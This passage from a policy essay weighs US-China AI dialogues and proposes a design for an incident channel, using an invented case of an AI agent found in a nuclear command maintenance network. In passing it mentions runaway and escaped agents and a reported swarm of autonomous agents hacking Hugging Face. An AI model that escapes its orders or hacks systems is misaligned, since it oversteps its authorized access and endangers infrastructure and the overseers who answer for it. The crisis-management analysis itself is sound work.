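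The evidence that the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue helped is weaker. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* says five years of the dialogue's discussions laid the groundwork for the 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, say the dialogue also helped prepare the Geneva meeting that year. But Brookings is judging its own work, and CNAS describes the 2024 agreement as the product of a year of "grinding diplomacy". The United States had already made a similar promise with Britain and France in 2022, so American officials did not need the dialogue to give them the idea. The dialogue may have helped more in Beijing, by making the idea familiar before Biden raised it with Xi.

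Washington and Beijing announced an incident channel about two weeks after the experts published their September 2026 proposals, but American officials may already have been preparing it. Finance officials negotiated the channel, whereas Jiang had asked for a military line. The governments adopted none of the red lines.

One objection to these meetings is that nobody in them can speak for the Pentagon or the PLA. Qi Haotian of Peking University, writing in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, thinks unofficial dialogues have had "tangible policy impact". But he also wants governments to break through "bureaucratic barriers" and bring the results into military decisions, which suggests that the results seldom reach those decisions now.

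The objection applies more strongly to the Chinese side. An American participant may return to office after an election, but a retired Chinese officer is unlikely to command troops again. Kyle Chan of Brookings wants official talks as well, because Chinese participants need a "green light from the top", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Participants in unofficial meetings can still pass on a warning, as retired officers did before Milley's call in 2020, and they can write a draft for officials to use later.

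### Designing an incident channel

Such a draft could start with the channel that the governments agreed on in September but have not publicly described. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reported that the two sides hoped to reach a common view of risks such as runaway agents, so a runaway agent may be one reason to send a message.

Experts have published parts of a design. The right-hand column combines their ideas with some additions that an exercise could test.

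| Question | What experts have proposed | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who staffs it? | Sun: designated contact points | A duty officer, a military liaison officer, an engineer and an interpreter, day and night |
| What triggers a message? | Sun and Kahl: agreed classes of incident | An AI system has left its orders, or has no known owner, and could affect the other side's forces or vital networks |
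| What does it contain? | Qi: time, affected sector, likely source, signs of fakery, steps to contain it | The same, plus any military precautions the sender plans |
| How does the recipient know it is real? | Kahl: agreed checks for text and voice | Codes exchanged in person, and a call back on a known number |
| How soon is a reply due? | No deadline in these proposals | Receipt in 10 minutes, a first answer in an hour, then updates every two hours |
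| How does it reach commanders? | Jiang: a dedicated military hotline | The liaison officer tells the military operations center at once |

The United States already has a suitable office in the State Department, one of two centers that Washington and Moscow opened in 1988 to exchange notices about nuclear weapons. The two governments agreed in 2013 to use the centers for cyber incidents too, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used the link to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. In China, the Foreign Ministry's arms control department already handles AI, according to AsiaOne. If these two offices were used, Bessent and He Lifeng would hand the line over to diplomats, and each office would still need a military officer present.

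Lim and Kok point out that the proposed alert system leaves out the private sector. They report that in July 2026 a swarm of 700 autonomous OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A company may know that its agent has escaped long before any ministry does, so each developer should know which office in its own country to call. That office should decide whether to warn the other government.

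The trigger for using the line needs firm limits. Lonergan notes that China also sees AI as a risk to the Communist Party's hold on power, so Beijing might want to report an embarrassing AI-generated video. Dong Ting, a Chinese scholar, has proposed that the two countries consult for a few hours before responding politically to such material. That could be useful if a fake video showed an attack, but duty officers would learn to ignore a line full of complaints about political speech. The line should be reserved for fakes that could start a fight, and diplomats should handle other disputes about content during office hours.

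Qi would also have the officers on the channel establish only whether an anomaly is "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading", and leave blame for later. This makes a quick reply more realistic, because an officer can say that an agent is still spreading without admitting whose it is. Jiang would let a government describe an operation as accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation.

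As with Ruhl's text line, confirming receipt would not commit anyone to anything, and neither would a first answer of "still checking". A strict deadline for a full explanation would just be missed. To check that the line works, operators could send each other test messages every hour, as the staff of the Washington-Moscow hotline did.

### An intruder in a nuclear network

Suppose that at 2 a.m. on a winter Saturday in Washington (3 p.m. in Beijing), American technicians find an AI agent in a maintenance network linked to nuclear command and control. The agent can't launch a weapon, but nobody knows what other systems it has reached. It runs on a Chinese model that anyone can download, so the technicians can't tell from the model who is operating it. The case is invented, and the delays in the middle column are based on the precedents of 2001 and 2023.

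| Hours after discovery | With today's arrangements | With a rehearsed channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Technicians isolate the network and tell their commanders | The same |
| 1 | Officials debate whether the Pentagon, the State Department or the Treasury should call Beijing | Washington sends a short message, and a Chinese duty officer confirms receipt |
| 2 | The Pentagon proposes a call between defense leaders; a Chinese officer passes the request upward | Beijing answers that it is still checking and asks whether the agent is spreading |
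| 4 | With no answer, Washington sends up command aircraft that could direct its forces if ground systems failed | Washington gives notice of the same flights and says it has not changed the readiness of its weapons |
| 6 | Chinese commanders see the aircraft and disperse mobile missiles | Chinese commanders have the notice and keep their missiles where they are |
| 12 | Leaders speak for the first time and must explain the aircraft and missiles as well as the agent | Beijing reports the same agent in one of its own networks, and engineers compare how they contained it |
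| 24 | Both forces remain on alert while investigators look for the operator | The aircraft have landed, and investigators are still looking for the operator |

In both versions, the danger is that each side can mistake the other's precautions for preparations to attack. The agent itself does no damage. A channel is therefore useful even if nobody finds out who sent the agent, because Washington can use it to explain what its aircraft are doing before Chinese commanders have to guess.

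The better outcome depends on a Chinese officer being allowed to confirm receipt and say "still checking" without asking first. If Beijing hasn't given the officer that authority beforehand, the American message may sit unanswered, however good the equipment is. The American duty officer also needs standing permission to send the message, or will spend the first hour looking for someone who can approve it.

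Washington might also have good reasons to stay silent. Cyber officers may want to watch the agent to learn who controls it, and a message would warn China if China were the operator. The message would also reveal that someone had got into a sensitive network. A reasonable compromise is to describe the network only as "military communications" and to send the message before taking any precaution that China could see.

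If China had sent the agent, it would probably deny doing so, and the denial would be weak evidence. So the technicians must isolate the network without waiting for an answer. The notice about the aircraft could still help, since even a government that spies on a nuclear network doesn't want to start a nuclear war by accident. But the notice couldn't rule out an attack, so American commanders would have to keep watching.

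Jiang describes one country's defensive AI responding automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistaking the response for an attack and retaliating. Some exchanges like this would end before anyone could send a message, so the two countries would need to agree on a rule beforehand. For example, the rule could let defensive software isolate its own country's computers but require an order from a person before it acts inside the rival's networks. Sisson proposed a similar rule for the most dangerous targets.

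### Which other preparations are worth the effort?

Shared definitions are most useful where an officer has to act on them. The two governments' duty officers need to know what counts as an accidental disruption, but the governments don't need a common definition of intelligence. Kahl has suggested defining accidental disruption, along with its intentional and more destructive versions. A complete vocabulary could take many years at the pace of the existing glossaries, so the experts should start with the few terms that appear in the message.

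"Human control" is one of the harder terms to define. Sun warns that a person who nominally controls a system often gives only formal approval and has little real chance to intervene, which may be what happened at Minab. Jiang, in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, calls for more research on real military uses before anyone can define meaningful control. While that research continues, each side could describe how much time its officers have, what information they see and how they stop the system. The other side would learn more from these descriptions than from an agreed adjective such as "meaningful".

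Mixed delegations of officials and engineers would take little effort to arrange and could prevent another mismatch like the one in Geneva in 2024. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose that each country send senior officials together with engineers from its main government agencies. The officials can approve next steps, and the engineers can tell whether the other side's answers make sense. For talks on an incident channel, each delegation should also include an officer from a military operations center, because someone in that job would have to act on the messages. The two governments could exchange lists of names and specialties before each meeting.

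A joint exercise would probably do the most to speed up a real response, because it would show who lacks permission to act. Sun has proposed joint crisis simulations. Kahl suggests that the two militaries notify each other of peacetime exercises with AI systems, such as drone swarms, and share the safety lessons afterwards. There is some evidence that scenarios help people discuss specifics. The Tsinghua center and the Swiss Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue held four rounds of unofficial talks between Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025. According to the Tsinghua center's report, the talks moved from classifying risks to working through scenarios and then to specific confidence-building measures.

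A joint exercise would show each military how the other makes decisions, so neither would want to rehearse its real nuclear procedures. Retired officers could first play through a scenario with two invented countries. Serving duty officers could then exchange test messages on a day their superiors chose without telling them. Missing a deadline in a test would be embarrassing, but much less dangerous than missing one during an incident.

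If governments agreed on an agenda beforehand, they wouldn't have to spend the first meeting arguing about what to discuss. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest starting with AI-assisted cyberattacks, help with making weapons of mass destruction, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. They would leave out export controls, pressure on China to stop releasing downloadable models, and Chinese access to American models. Access is already a source of tension, since Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Mythos. Their list doesn't cover weapons that get out of control or nuclear command, so the militaries would need a short agenda of their own.

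### A technical exchange or binding limits?

MacCarthy and Schonander want engineers and officials to compare how they test and control models, without bargaining. This fits Sheehan's idea of safety "in parallel". MacCarthy and Schonander see the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as a similar case, in which each government wanted to keep humans in control for its own reasons and the two negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

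Such an exchange could begin at once because it needs no inspectors or concessions. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said at a Brookings event covered by China Daily that arms control was not a suitable framework at this stage. He said the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data for arms control negotiations. Kahl adds that an observer can hardly tell whether a military drone contains AI.

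The argument for limits is that exchanging information still leaves both countries free to deploy dangerous systems as fast as they like, so accidents could increase even if the two communicated well about them. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who favors tighter chip controls, wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and modestly constrain American capabilities. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urges the two governments to consider managing the speed of the most advanced AI work. Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, told the South China Morning Post that he would like them to discuss a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds, which scientists would define. He accepts that a global convention is unrealistic for now.

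These arguments are about different dangers. An exchange and a channel can reduce errors in systems that both countries intend to use, while only a limit could keep them from building something they both consider too dangerous. A limit would need far more agreement and checking, and if the channel had to wait for one, neither side would have a way to explain an accident until then.

The narrow red lines that Sisson and Jiang propose fall somewhere between the two. A promise that AI will never attack nuclear command systems on its own doesn't require counting chips or models. But it could discourage honesty, because a government whose AI agent accidentally entered such a network would have to admit that it had broken the promise. The promise should therefore treat an accident differently if the government reports it quickly and helps to stop it.

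Experts could start drafting wider limits now, even if neither government is ready to negotiate them. The treaty on missile defenses came eight years after Ruina and Gell-Mann made their case at Pugwash. At that pace, a threshold that scientists proposed today would take effect in 2034, long after the models they had in mind were obsolete. Scientists would do better to define the threshold by what a system may do without a human order than by the computing power used to train it.
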